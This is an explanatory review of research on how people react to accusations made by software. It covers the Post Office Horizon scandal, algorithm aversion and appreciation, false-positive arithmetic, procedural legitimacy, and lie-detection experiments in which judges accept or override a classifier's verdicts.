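# Whether People Accept or Resist Accusations of Wrongdoing Made by Machines

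## What a machine accusation is and what it means to accept one

From about September 1999, the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Faults in the system sometimes made it display losses that had never happened. The Post Office treated the figures as reliable and demanded the missing money from sub-postmasters, who ran the branches. Between 2000 and 2013, it also prosecuted sub-postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales for theft, false accounting and fraud. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that had not occurred.

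Software now plays a similar part in universities, welfare offices and social media companies, where it helps determine who cheated, defrauded the state or broke the platform's rules. A machine accusation is a claim by software that a particular person or agent has broken a rule. Horizon fits that definition imperfectly because it reported only how much money a branch was short. Post Office staff added the claims that somebody had taken the money and that the sub-postmaster had to answer for it. The reported shortfall was therefore closer to a flag, which is a machine's signal that a case is suspicious. A person may or may not turn a flag into an accusation.

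A prediction is weaker than a flag because it concerns something that has not happened yet. A score that puts a benefit claimant in a high-risk group for misreporting income next year is not an accusation. An automated penalty is a consequence that software imposes directly, such as a locked account or a reduced payment. It may come with no stated charge, leaving the recipient to work out what she supposedly did. In practice these categories overlap. If an official forwards every flag without reading the file, the flag becomes the accusation, even if the official procedure does not call it one.

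### Why an accusation is more than advice

Most research on how people respond to machine judgements concerns advice, such as forecasts, estimates and recommendations. An accusation involves more than advice does. In *On Answering Accusations in Controversies*, the linguist Fritz (2005) explains that someone who accuses another person of smoking a cigarette asserts that the person smoked it, and is also committed to the claims that smoking it was bad and that the smoker could have done otherwise. The accused can answer these parts respectively by denying the act, justifying it, or offering an excuse. Fritz also lists other replies, including apologising, asking for proof, questioning whether the accuser is entitled to accuse, and accusing back.

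Software usually bears on only one of these parts, the question of fact. A program can compare two sets of figures and report a mismatch. The people who designed the process either decided in advance whether a mismatch breaks a rule and whether the person is at fault, or never considered those questions. Someone with a good excuse can therefore be worse off than someone who denies the facts, because the process may have no way to consider an excuse. Asking for proof can be just as hard when the accusation rests only on a score. Contestability is the extent to which an accused person can learn the grounds of an accusation, answer it and have it changed, and some legal systems give people rights to it.

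*Accusatory Discourse* (Castor, 2015) describes accusations as labelling and blaming agents, and connects them with power through the norms they enforce. According to *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), a false accusation harms both people: the accused bears the stigma of being called a liar, and the accuser may have to answer for ruining a reputation without cause. The paper treats this as one reason people hold back from accusing others, along with the tendency, described by truth-default theory, to believe what they hear unless something prompts suspicion. Software could weaken this restraint, because a person who merely passes on a machine's verdict may feel less accountable for it and more distant from the person it hurts.

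Someone who accepts a false machine accusation therefore mostly harms another person, who may lose money, a job or a good name, whereas someone who follows a bad stock tip loses their own money. This is a reason for caution in applying the results of the founding experiments described below to accusations, because those experiments were all about forecasting and estimation.

### Who accepts, and what they accept

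The accused is the target of a machine accusation, the decider is the person who must act on it, and the bystander is everyone else. In the Horizon cases, the sub-postmasters were the accused. Post Office investigators, magistrates and jurors were deciders. Customers, neighbours and newspaper readers were bystanders.

These people know different things. The accused often knows whether the accusation is true, though a sub-postmaster faced with an unexplained shortfall might reasonably have wondered whether an assistant had made a mistake. The decider does not know, and can err by punishing an innocent person or letting a guilty one go. The bystander has little information and little at stake, and most respondents in any general opinion survey are bystanders. Public trust in software to detect fraud may therefore be very weak evidence of how people feel when they receive a letter accusing them.

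"Accepting" a machine accusation can mean at least four things:

- believing that it is true;
- complying with what follows from it, by paying, confessing or leaving;
- calling it fair;
- letting it stand without an appeal.

Suppose till software shows a shop assistant £200 short. She is certain that she took nothing, but a dispute would take weeks and she might lose her job, so she pays. She has complied without appealing, though she thinks the accusation is false and unfair. Her employer's records now contain another case that ended in payment. Conversely, a driver may know that a speed camera was right but think its location is unfair, and appeal in the hope that the authority won't reply in time.

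Horizon put many sub-postmasters in the shop assistant's position. In July 2025, reporting on the inquiry's findings, the BBC described sub-postmasters who had to repay money, often tens of thousands of pounds. Some used their life savings and others went bankrupt. Leanne Young, who ran a branch in Bristol between 2006 and 2009, sold her home to pay off the debt after a false prosecution, and her parents sold theirs. Yet according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, sub-postmasters had been complaining that the data were false almost from the moment the system arrived. Treating their payments as acceptance would have led to the wrong conclusion that the system worked.

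An appeal rate alone doesn't show why the rest of the accused did not appeal. If 2% of accused people appeal, the other 98% may include people who are guilty, don't know they can appeal, lack the time or money, or think an appeal would fail.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Discussions of this subject often use the psychological terms algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion is giving a judgement less weight because it came from a machine rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more weight for that reason. Each term comes from a set of experiments that were narrower than people often remember.

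Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with about 2,400 participants in their final samples. In the first study, participants played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result each time. Others made the 15 forecasts themselves, others did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students would determine their cash bonus.

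The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model on the student task, and 90–97% more when ranking US states by airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model beat the human, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model perform. Seeing human errors did not consistently lower confidence in humans. The pattern also held when the rival forecaster was another participant, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

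Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in a machine after seeing it err. The finding applies differently to the accused and the decider. An innocent person accused by a machine has just seen it make a serious mistake, while a decider who never learns how the cases turned out has seen no mistakes and is closer to the control group.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, noticed that others were citing the 2015 work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although participants in its control groups had picked the model more often than the human. Their own six experiments mostly used a finer measure, weight on advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and revises:

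weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight on advice is 0 if a participant ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds; the true weight was 164. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and averaging is a very simple algorithm. The weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. A person who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore have moved, on average, to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one.

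The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on such advice less than lay people did. Both findings matter for accusations. An accused person can compare the machine's output with her own knowledge of what happened, and many of the people who judge accusations, such as teachers and fraud investigators, regard themselves as experts.

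Later reviews tried to reconcile the two lines of work. *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2024) found that researchers did not agree on what the two terms meant or how to measure them. Some studies had people compare an algorithm with a human adviser, others with their own judgement, and others with some combination of these. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies. It measured differences in Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a judgement tailored to the individual. When either condition was not met, they favoured humans (d = −0.50).

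It is unclear which side of that divide an accusation falls on. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a summary of the same meta-analysis, gives fraud detection as a case where people tend to favour AI, and job interviews and medical diagnosis as cases where they want someone who can see their particular circumstances. In fraud detection, the decider has many files to sort, but the accused is concerned with her own file and the reasons behind the accusation. If the framework is right, the people who use a system could appreciate it while the people it accuses are averse to it. Qin and colleagues also found appreciation stronger in what people said about AI than in what they did with it, so attitudes should not be read as behaviour.

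Aversion looks weaker and less permanent in a second meta-analysis. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered two decades of consumer experiments, with 440 effects and 76,142 participants. The average effect was mildly negative (d = −0.21), but it was smaller in more realistic studies and approached zero in the most recent years. However, responses were more negative in some areas, including public safety, which is probably closer to accusation than most consumer products are.

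Any claim of aversion or appreciation needs a comparison with a human who makes the same judgement. If 40% of deciders reject a program's verdict that someone lied, they may be averse to machines, or they may be reluctant to call anyone a liar on anyone's word. If 40% also reject a human investigator's identical verdict, the machine made no difference. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 participants judged whether written statements were true with the help of a fictitious lie detector. They departed further from its output when it indicated a lie than when it indicated the truth. The researchers call this an aversion to confident algorithmic predictions, but no group saw the same verdicts under a human's name, so the experiment cannot show whether the resistance had anything to do with the machine.

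Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, compared reactions to AI and human failures. In their first experiment, 541 American adults read about a bad result, either a fatal operation or a lost lawsuit over stolen savings. The doctor or jury was human for some readers and an AI for others. On a five-point scale of fairness, the human averaged 2.72 and the AI 2.28. Readers judged the AI more harshly for failing to perform consistently, but excused it somewhat because they thought it had less control over the outcome. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people rated risk assessments in areas such as banking and law enforcement lower when they were attributed to an algorithm than when identical assessments were attributed to a human.

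The choice of human matters too. A researcher could probably find appreciation of an algorithm by comparing it with "a randomly chosen participant" and aversion to it by comparing it with a veteran fraud inspector.

### How many flagged people are innocent

People are sometimes right to give a machine accusation little weight. How much weight it deserves depends on the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases the system wrongly flags, and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the wrongdoing occurred. People tend to ask only about the false positive rate.

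If a system detects 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent, the share of its accusations that are false depends on how many of the people it checks are guilty. If 1,000 out of 10,000 people are guilty, the system flags 900 of them and 90 of the 9,000 innocent people, so 9% of those flagged are innocent. If only 100 are guilty, it flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 innocent people, so 52% of those flagged are innocent.

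When the false positive rate is much lower, far fewer of the people flagged are innocent. If 10% of 10,000 people are guilty and the rate is 0.01%, the system flags 0.9 innocent people on average, and about one flagged person in a thousand is innocent.

| Guilty among 10,000 | False positive rate | Guilty flagged | Innocent flagged | Innocent share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
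| 100 (1%) | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 0.01% | 900 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 100 (1%) | 0.01% | 90 | 0.99 | 1.1% |

If b is the base rate, s is the share of guilty cases that the system detects and f is the false positive rate, the innocent share of flagged people is f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + sb). The common mistake is to take f for this share, and so to read a 1% false positive rate as 99% certainty that a flagged person is guilty. In the second row of the table, a decider who reasoned that way would be wrong about more than half the people flagged.

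Real classifiers can do far worse than the one in the table. Von Schenk and colleagues trained a lie detector on written statements, half of them false. It flagged 81% of the lies but also wrongly flagged 47% of the true statements, so 63% of its accusations were correct. If only one statement in ten had been a lie, about 84% of its accusations would have been against people telling the truth.

This calculation is harder in practice for two reasons. The base rate is usually unknown, because the system exists to find out who is guilty, and organisations often screen the same person repeatedly. An innocent person who goes through 50 independent checks at a 1% false positive rate has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Real checks are seldom independent, because whatever triggered the software the first time, such as a writing style, is likely to trigger it again. The false flags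 are therefore concentrated on fewer people.

### Fairness and legitimacy

People can find a correct accusation unfair, and much of the research on why begins with Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, and his work on procedural justice. Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, including whether the person concerned had a hearing, not the fairness of the result. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) summarises Tyler's framework, in which fair procedure, good decision-making, decent treatment and trust in the authority's motives all lead people to see the authority as legitimate, which makes them more willing to comply and cooperate. Software might do well on some of these, for instance if people think it treats everyone alike. Giving people a hearing is harder, because an accused person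 who types her side into an online form may doubt that anyone reads it.

Outcome favourability is the tendency to call a procedure fair when one likes its result. It complicates almost any attempt to ask accused people about fairness, because an accusation is bad news for the guilty and the innocent alike. If 80% of accused students called the detection software unfair, that would not show that the procedure is bad or that a human accuser would have done better. Researchers have to hold the outcome constant, as Jones-Jang and Park did by giving every reader a bad one, or vary it separately from the procedure. Pan and colleagues varied it separately in a study of Facebook users, and found that agreement with a moderation decision affected the perceived legitimacy of the process more than the process itself did.

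Legitimacy has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people accept an authority as entitled to decide, while normative legitimacy is whether the authority is justified in deciding, whatever people think of it. Political scientists such as James Gibson study the perceived kind, and separate approval of a particular decision from "diffuse support", the general goodwill that lets people put up with decisions they dislike. Pan and colleagues cite Bush v. Gore, the US Supreme Court ruling that settled the contested 2000 presidential election. People complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably fall. An institution with this kind of support can pass some of it on to the software it adopts. But courts convicted sub-postmasters on figures from the Post Office's Horizon software, and public confidence in the Post Office could not have made those prosecutions justified.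 Conversely, a carefully built system with a generous right of reply could lose public acceptance after a few well-known mistakes.

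## Lie-detection experiments: whether people pass on a machine's accusation

An accusation of lying is about the simplest kind a researcher can study. The researcher knows which statements are false, everyone understands the rule against lying, and a participant can judge a short text in a minute. In the experiments below, participants read what a stranger wrote, see a program's verdict on it, and choose whether to call the stranger a liar.

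### Why people hesitate to call someone a liar

People seldom accuse others of lying unless prompted. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with truth-default theory, which holds that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, or a warning from a third party. This default works well in ordinary life, where most people rarely lie and a few prolific liars account for much of the lying, but not in experiments where half the statements are lies. Participants in these experiments recognise true statements more often than false ones, and overall they are right about half the time.

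Truth-default theory is about what people believe, but people who suspect a lie may still keep quiet because a wrong accusation could harm both the other person and themselves. A program's verdict could make them suspicious, or it could let them voice a suspicion they already had without feeling that the accusation is their own. Most experiments record only the final choice, so they have trouble telling these effects apart.

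### A lie detector under four conditions

Von Schenk and colleagues first asked 986 people online to describe something they planned to do the next weekend, and then to describe a false plan borrowed from another participant. Writers earned £2 if a later reader judged their statement true. Two research assistants removed poor answers, leaving 1,536 statements, half of them false, from 768 writers. The team trained BERT, an open-source language model from Google, on four-fifths of the statements and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every statement. The model classified about 67% of them correctly.

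Then 2,040 other people judged one statement each. A correct judgement earned £0.50. The judges knew that half of the statements in the pool were lies, and that the writer stood to lose money if they accused. The writers had no chance to reply. The researchers assigned the judges at random to four groups of 510:

- In Baseline, judges had no program and did not hear of one until afterwards.
- In Forced, every judge saw the program's verdict, "true statement" or "false statement".
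- In Choice, judges could buy the verdict for £0.05.
- In Blocked, judges got the same offer, but those who tried to buy learned that the verdict was unavailable and got their money back.

Judges in the last three groups knew that the program did better than people on average, but not how often it was right.

In Baseline, 19% of judges accused the writer of lying, and only 41% of their accusations were correct. A judge who cannot tell truth from lies has an even chance of winning the £0.50 whether she accuses or not, so a slight wish to spare the writer's bonus is enough to stop her from accusing. The 81% who did not accuse may therefore include people who suspected a lie.

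The table below gives the published percentages as counts. The last row shows what the counts would have been if all 510 judges had repeated the program's verdict.

| Condition | Accusations by 510 judges | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98 (19%) | 40 | 58 |
| Blocked | 118 (23%) | 55 | 63 |
| Forced | 155 (30%) | 94 | 61 |
| Choice | 162 (32%) | 83 | 79 |
| Program alone | 326 (64%) | 206 | 120 |

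In Forced, seeing the program's verdict more than doubled the number of correct accusations and hardly changed the number of false ones. Still, only 131 of the 326 judges who saw the verdict "lie" (40%) accused the writer. Of those who saw "true", 87% followed the verdict. The program's accusations were right 63% of the time, so judges who saw "lie" won about 32p on average if they accused and about 18p if they kept quiet. They did not know the 63% figure. Compared with the program alone, the judges' reluctance to accuse roughly halved the number of truthful writers accused and more than halved the number of lies caught.

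The Choice group behaved very differently once they had a verdict. Only 160 of the 510 judges bought one. Of the 106 buyers whose verdict was "lie", 90 (85%) accused the writer. Of the 54 whose verdict was "true", three did.

### Who asks for a verdict

The 85% may partly reflect that people who seek out a lie detector already want to accuse someone, but this can explain only a small part of the gap in accusation rates between judges who asked for a verdict and those who did not. In the Choice condition, where judges who asked for a verdict received one, the rates were 58% and 20%. In the Blocked condition, which the researchers included to test this explanation, judges who asked for a verdict did not get one. The rates there were 28% and 21%, a difference that fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The overall accusation rate in Blocked was also not significantly higher than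 in Baseline, so merely knowing about a lie detector is unlikely to make people more willing to accuse.

The Blocked condition cannot rule out that the people who ask for a verdict are those most willing to believe a machine, or that asking and paying for a verdict commits people to it. Von Schenk and colleagues raise the second possibility and suggest that a free verdict might attract more users but that they might follow it less.

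Some arithmetic favours the idea that buyers were simply a different kind of person. Suppose that the Forced group contained the same mix of people as the Choice group. About 31% of them would have bought a verdict, and they accuse 84.9% of the time when it is "lie". The other 69% ignore it and accuse 19.7% of the time, as non-buyers did in Choice. The predicted accusation rate after a verdict of "lie" is then

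0.31 × 84.9% + 0.69 × 19.7% ≈ 40%

and the observed rate was 40%. For a verdict of "true" the same method predicts about 15%, and the observed rate was 13%. The researchers did a rougher version of this sum for the overall rate and concluded that people who would not have asked for the verdict disregarded it completely.

On this reading, the 40% is an average of a third of people who nearly always repeat the machine's accusation and two-thirds who ignore it. However, the same average could arise if everyone gave the verdict a little weight. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the Forced judges whether they would have wanted the verdict. A better design would ask every judge, then show the verdict to a random half of those who said yes and a random half of those who said no.

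In workplaces, the people who choose detection software are often not the ones who see its flags. An organisation that buys the software has asked for its verdicts, like the buyers in the Choice condition. An employee who finds a flag on a file may never have wanted one, and is closer to the judges in the Forced condition.

### Whether the machine takes the blame

A machine's verdict of "lie" gives a judge information, and it may also let her shift responsibility for an accusation. She can tell herself, and anyone who complains, that the machine made it. Von Schenk and colleagues call this transfer of accountability a plausible explanation for the 85%, but they doubt it is the only one.

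Their doubts come from questions that judges answered at the end. Judges were more likely to request a verdict if they thought the program outperformed the average person or themselves, and less likely if they thought it often accused truthful people. The effects were modest. Judges who rated the program one standard deviation higher relative to the average person were 6.5 percentage points more likely to request a verdict. How guilty judges expected to feel about a wrong accusation made no detectable difference. If they had bought verdicts mainly to have something else to blame, those who expected to feel the most guilt should have been the most likely to buy them, so it looks more like judges were trying to get the answer right.

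Two features of the experiment weaken that evidence. Judges answered the questions after learning whether their own judgement had been correct, so buyers in the Choice group already knew whether the program's verdict was right. More importantly, judges never had to account for an accusation, so they had little responsibility to shift. They were anonymous, the writers could not complain, and each encounter ended after about four minutes. Judges in the Forced group got the verdict free and could have used it to excuse an accusation, yet 60% of those who saw the verdict "lie" did not accuse. But a welfare officer who must sign a letter, or defend it to a superior, has far more reason to want such an excuse. A proper test of the explanation would vary whether judges must justify themselves to the person they accuse, and measure whether they rely on the program more when they must.

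### Whether people reject confident accusations

An experiment by Loconte and colleagues, which appeared in December 2025 and later in *Computers in Human Behavior*, seems to point the other way, but its data support a less interesting conclusion than the one the researchers drew. They concluded that the more confident an AI is that someone is lying, the more people resist it. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) repeated this conclusion for a general audience and explained that people don't want to accuse others of lying.

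The 373 participants each judged ten statements about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. A note with each statement gave a reason the writer might have lied, such as a larger insurance payment. Participants also saw a score from an AI lie detector, running from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful), with values near zero meaning the AI was unsure. They then gave their own answer on an identical slider, initially set to zero. The researchers made up the scores rather than using a real AI. They set the scores to be right either 54% or 89% of the time and told each participant which accuracy rate applied.

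The researchers measured resistance as the participant's score minus the AI's. When the AI's verdict was "deceptive", participants' final scores were on average 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's. When its verdict was "truthful", their scores were on average 5.3 points closer to "deceptive". The gap was largest when the AI was most confident. The researchers had predicted the reverse for the accurate AI, since a reliable adviser should be more persuasive when it is confident.

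A judge with no particular dislike of accusations would produce the same figures. Suppose that she leans 7 points towards "truthful" whatever the AI's score is, and otherwise moves half of the way from zero to that score:

judge's score = 7 + 0.5 × AI's score

The AI's scores were spread evenly over five levels of confidence, so their average distance from zero was about 25. If the AI's score is −25, this judge answers 7 − 12.5 = −5.5, which is 19.5 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's score. If the AI's score is +25, she answers 7 + 12.5 = 19.5, which is 5.5 points closer to "deceptive". The observed average differences were 19.4 and 5.3 points.

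The formula also reproduces the increase in measured resistance as the AI's confidence rises. A participant who moves halfway to the AI's score ends up further from it when the score is more extreme. At −10 she stops 12 points short of the AI, and at −45 she stops 29.5 points short, though she has treated both accusations the same way. Even a participant who never touched the slider would appear in the data to have strongly resisted confident verdicts.

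If people especially resisted confident accusations, their lean towards "truthful" should grow as the AI became more confident. This can be checked with the paper's supplement, which gives people's average deviations from the AI's score at each level of confidence. The lean is the average of the two deviations at each level, one for "lying" scores and one for "truthful" scores. The tendency to stop short of the AI's score shifts them equally in opposite directions, so it cancels out.

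| AI's confidence (distance from zero) | 54% AI, "deceptive" | 54% AI, "truthful" | Lean | 89% AI, "deceptive" | 89% AI, "truthful" | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 10–19 | 15.9 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 20–29 | 21.0 | −10.2 | 5.4 | 14.9 | −3.7 | 5.6 |
| 30–39 | 27.2 | −12.1 | 7.6 | 25.2 | −8.5 | 8.4 |
| 40–50 | 39.5 | −22.6 | 8.4 | 26.4 | −15.1 | 5.7 |

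The lean stays between about 5 and 8 points and does not rise with the AI's confidence. It appears even in the top row, where the AI's confidence was too low for it to accuse anybody. This looks like the ordinary truth bias that people show when no machine is involved.

Loconte and colleagues have better evidence for their simpler claim that an AI's confidence does not persuade people in proportion. With the accurate AI, participants moved about three-quarters of the way to its score when that score was 10–19 points from zero, but only about half of the way when it was 40–50 points from zero. With the inaccurate AI, the share fell from a little under a half to a little under a third. But participants discounted confident reassurance as much as confident accusation. Discounting confidence was sensible with the inaccurate AI, since its 54% accuracy did not justify certainty. In other settings,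 people may find confident advice more persuasive. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that low-confidence recommendations led users to reject even accurate advice.

The experiment gave participants little reason to hesitate before accusing someone. They earned nothing extra for being right, and the instructions mentioned no consequence for a writer they called a liar. The researchers acknowledge both points and suggest that stakes might have made people even more cautious.

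Participants did make the accurate AI's judgements worse. The researchers measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more truthful score than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accurate AI had an AUC of 0.90 alone and 0.76 when people used it. The inaccurate AI had 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, which is not a significant difference. An AUC of 0.76 does not mean that people were right 76% of the time, although Setionago's article implies it does.

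The AUC must have fallen from 0.90 because people changed the AI's scores more for some statements than for others, in ways that had little to do with which statements were true. Caution about accusing cannot by itself explain the drop. If everyone had halved the AI's score and added 7 points, the ranking of statements would have stayed the same, and so would the AUC. People relied on their own ability to spot lies, which was poor, and those who thought they could outperform the AI departed further from its scores.

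### Asked-for and unasked-for verdicts

Von Schenk and colleagues found that lie detectors increase accusations, and Loconte and colleagues found that people hold back from a lie detector's accusations. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because nobody in Loconte and colleagues' experiment chose to see the AI's score. Its participants are therefore more like von Schenk and colleagues' Forced judges, who passed on 40% of the accusations they were shown, than the judges who bought the lie detector's result and passed on 85%.

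It also matters whether judges answer on a slider or with a plain yes or no. Given a score of −25, the judge in the formula above ends at −5.5, barely on the "lie" side of the slider, and for any score weaker than −14 she ends on the "truthful" side. If she had to answer yes or no, as von Schenk's judges did, she would reject mild accusations and be nearly undecided about middling ones. A group of such judges, each with some doubts of her own, could easily accuse less than half the time. Slider averages can also hide differences between participants. If half of them copied the AI's score and the other half ignored it and leaned slightly towards "truthful", the average would look the same as if everyone had gone halfway.

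### Reviewers who can overrule the machine

Organisations that use detection software often answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) tested how that decision affects accuracy. The researchers trained a classifier on statements about people's plans for the coming week, and it judged about 69% of unseen statements correctly. Then 586 people rated statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), with a £0.25 bonus for each correct answer. One group worked alone, with the slider starting at 50. For the other two groups, the slider started at the classifier's score. One of these groups could move it anywhere, and the other could move it by at most ten points.

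| Who decided | Correct overall | Lies caught | Truth-tellers wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 40% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 26% |

People who were free to overrule the classifier made almost the same decisions as people who had never seen it, and both groups' verdicts matched the classifier's 47% of the time.

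Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute this to the truth bias, noting that reviewers moved deceptive statements towards "truthful" almost twice as far as they moved truthful ones. That comparison has the same weakness as Loconte's. The classifier's score started higher for most lies, so a reviewer who ignored it would have to move the slider further to reach her usual answer. The final verdicts do not depend on the starting point, and they suggest that reviewers were more indifferent to the machine than resistant to its accusations.

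The effect on accused people was mixed. If 1,000 people made statements and 100 of them were lying, the classifier alone would accuse 76 liars and 360 truth-tellers. After free review, the accusations would fall to 25 liars and 216 truth-tellers. That would spare 144 innocent people, but about 10% of the people still accused would be liars, the same as the share among everyone who made a statement. The reviewers cut the number of accusations without getting any better at picking which ones to keep, so whether a truth-teller was let off depended on luck.

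It is unclear why these reviewers ignored the machine while the judges in von Schenk's Forced group gave it some weight. Von Schenk's judges received a plain verdict and knew that the program beat people on average, whereas Kleinberg and Verschuere's reviewers saw only a position on a slider and knew only that it came from an AI trained on some statements.

### Knowing how good the machine is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) varied what people knew about a machine's quality. Participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They tried to pick the genuine contestant, earning money for correct answers, then saw an AI's pick and could switch to it. The researchers combined right and wrong guesses by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to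 create three advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The adviser that was 60% accurate helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy. The adviser that was 20% accurate did harm only when its accuracy was hidden, because people then abandoned correct answers of their own and did worse than they had without help. The researchers attribute this to people's assumption that an AI would be good at spotting lies, which led them to trust even a poor one.

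People relied too much on a bad machine here, whereas the judges in the other experiments relied too little on good ones. The difference may be in how much harm a wrong accusation does. Picking one contestant implies that the other two lied, but they did so on a game show some seventy years ago, and a wrong pick hurts nobody. When nobody can be hurt, people may go with what they expect of AI.

Disclosure also helped in Loconte's experiment, but participants still trusted the accurate AI too little and gave a good deal of weight to one that was hardly better than chance. Applying the earlier formula to each group separately gives the same 7-point lean in both. Participants went about 60% of the way to the scores of the AI that was right 89% of the time, and about 40% of the way to those of the AI that was right 54% of the time.

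### A human accuser for comparison

Neither von Schenk's experiment nor Loconte's had a human accuser for comparison, so neither can isolate distrust of machines. Von Schenk and colleagues describe the low demand for their program as algorithm aversion, but participants could not buy a human expert's verdict for the same £0.05, and perhaps only a third would have wanted that too.

The clearest recent comparison of this kind comes from school grading. A harsh mark is an unfavourable verdict on a person that somebody else has to let stand or correct, though it is not an accusation of wrongdoing. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers,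 which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the mark, and half that an algorithm had.

Teachers corrected only about half of the error in the harsh mark, whoever had suggested it. Their final marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points away when it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. For the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference. These teachers therefore deferred to the machine slightly more than to a colleague, and only when its mark was unfavourable. If people were especially resistant to machine accusations, the opposite would be expected.

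Teachers did this even though they rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios. Goulas and colleagues nevertheless attribute over half of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings. Teachers also gave their ratings after they had marked the exercise, so some may have rated the grader to fit what they had just done. The behaviour is better established than the reason for it. Teachers also didn't face the social risk of accusing someone of lying, since raising a mark offends nobody except perhaps the colleague who suggested the lower one. The absence of that risk may partly explain why the human's harsh mark fared worse.

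Moral judgements are closer to accusations. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a colleague known for selfishness. Most people were reluctant to call the refusal either good or bad. In the first experiment, they then learned that a manager, either human or AI, had judged it good or bad. Participants accepted negative judgements somewhat less readily than positive ones, and whether the manager was human or AI made no significant difference. This matches the lie-detection studies, where people resisted the accusation, and suggests they would have resisted a human's accusation too.

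In the second experiment, participants compared a human manager with an AI manager. They preferred the AI only when it approved of the employee's conduct and the human condemned it. When the AI condemned the conduct and the human approved, they had no clear preference. The researchers suspect that participants see a human who approves of withholding help as endorsing revenge, but see an AI that does so as only applying a rule. However, the researchers did not measure what participants thought of the managers' intentions.

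*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reviews earlier studies of courtroom settings and also finds conflicting results. In one, 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. In another, people thought a human judge's decisions were procedurally fairer than a robot judge's.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people think the machine is doing. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) separates checking whether someone has kept to an existing moral standard from deciding what is right. In one of its studies, with 302 participants, people were more willing to have an AI check compliance than make moral decisions, by about a third of a standard deviation. Those asked about checking were more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives,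 and so would not relax a standard out of self-interest. Those asked about moral decisions tended to say that such decisions need a human. Accusing someone of lying can involve either kind of task. Comparing a claimed expense with a receipt is checking, but deciding whether to believe a stranger's account of her operation is much closer to judging the person.

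## Fines and punishments: when people prefer a machine

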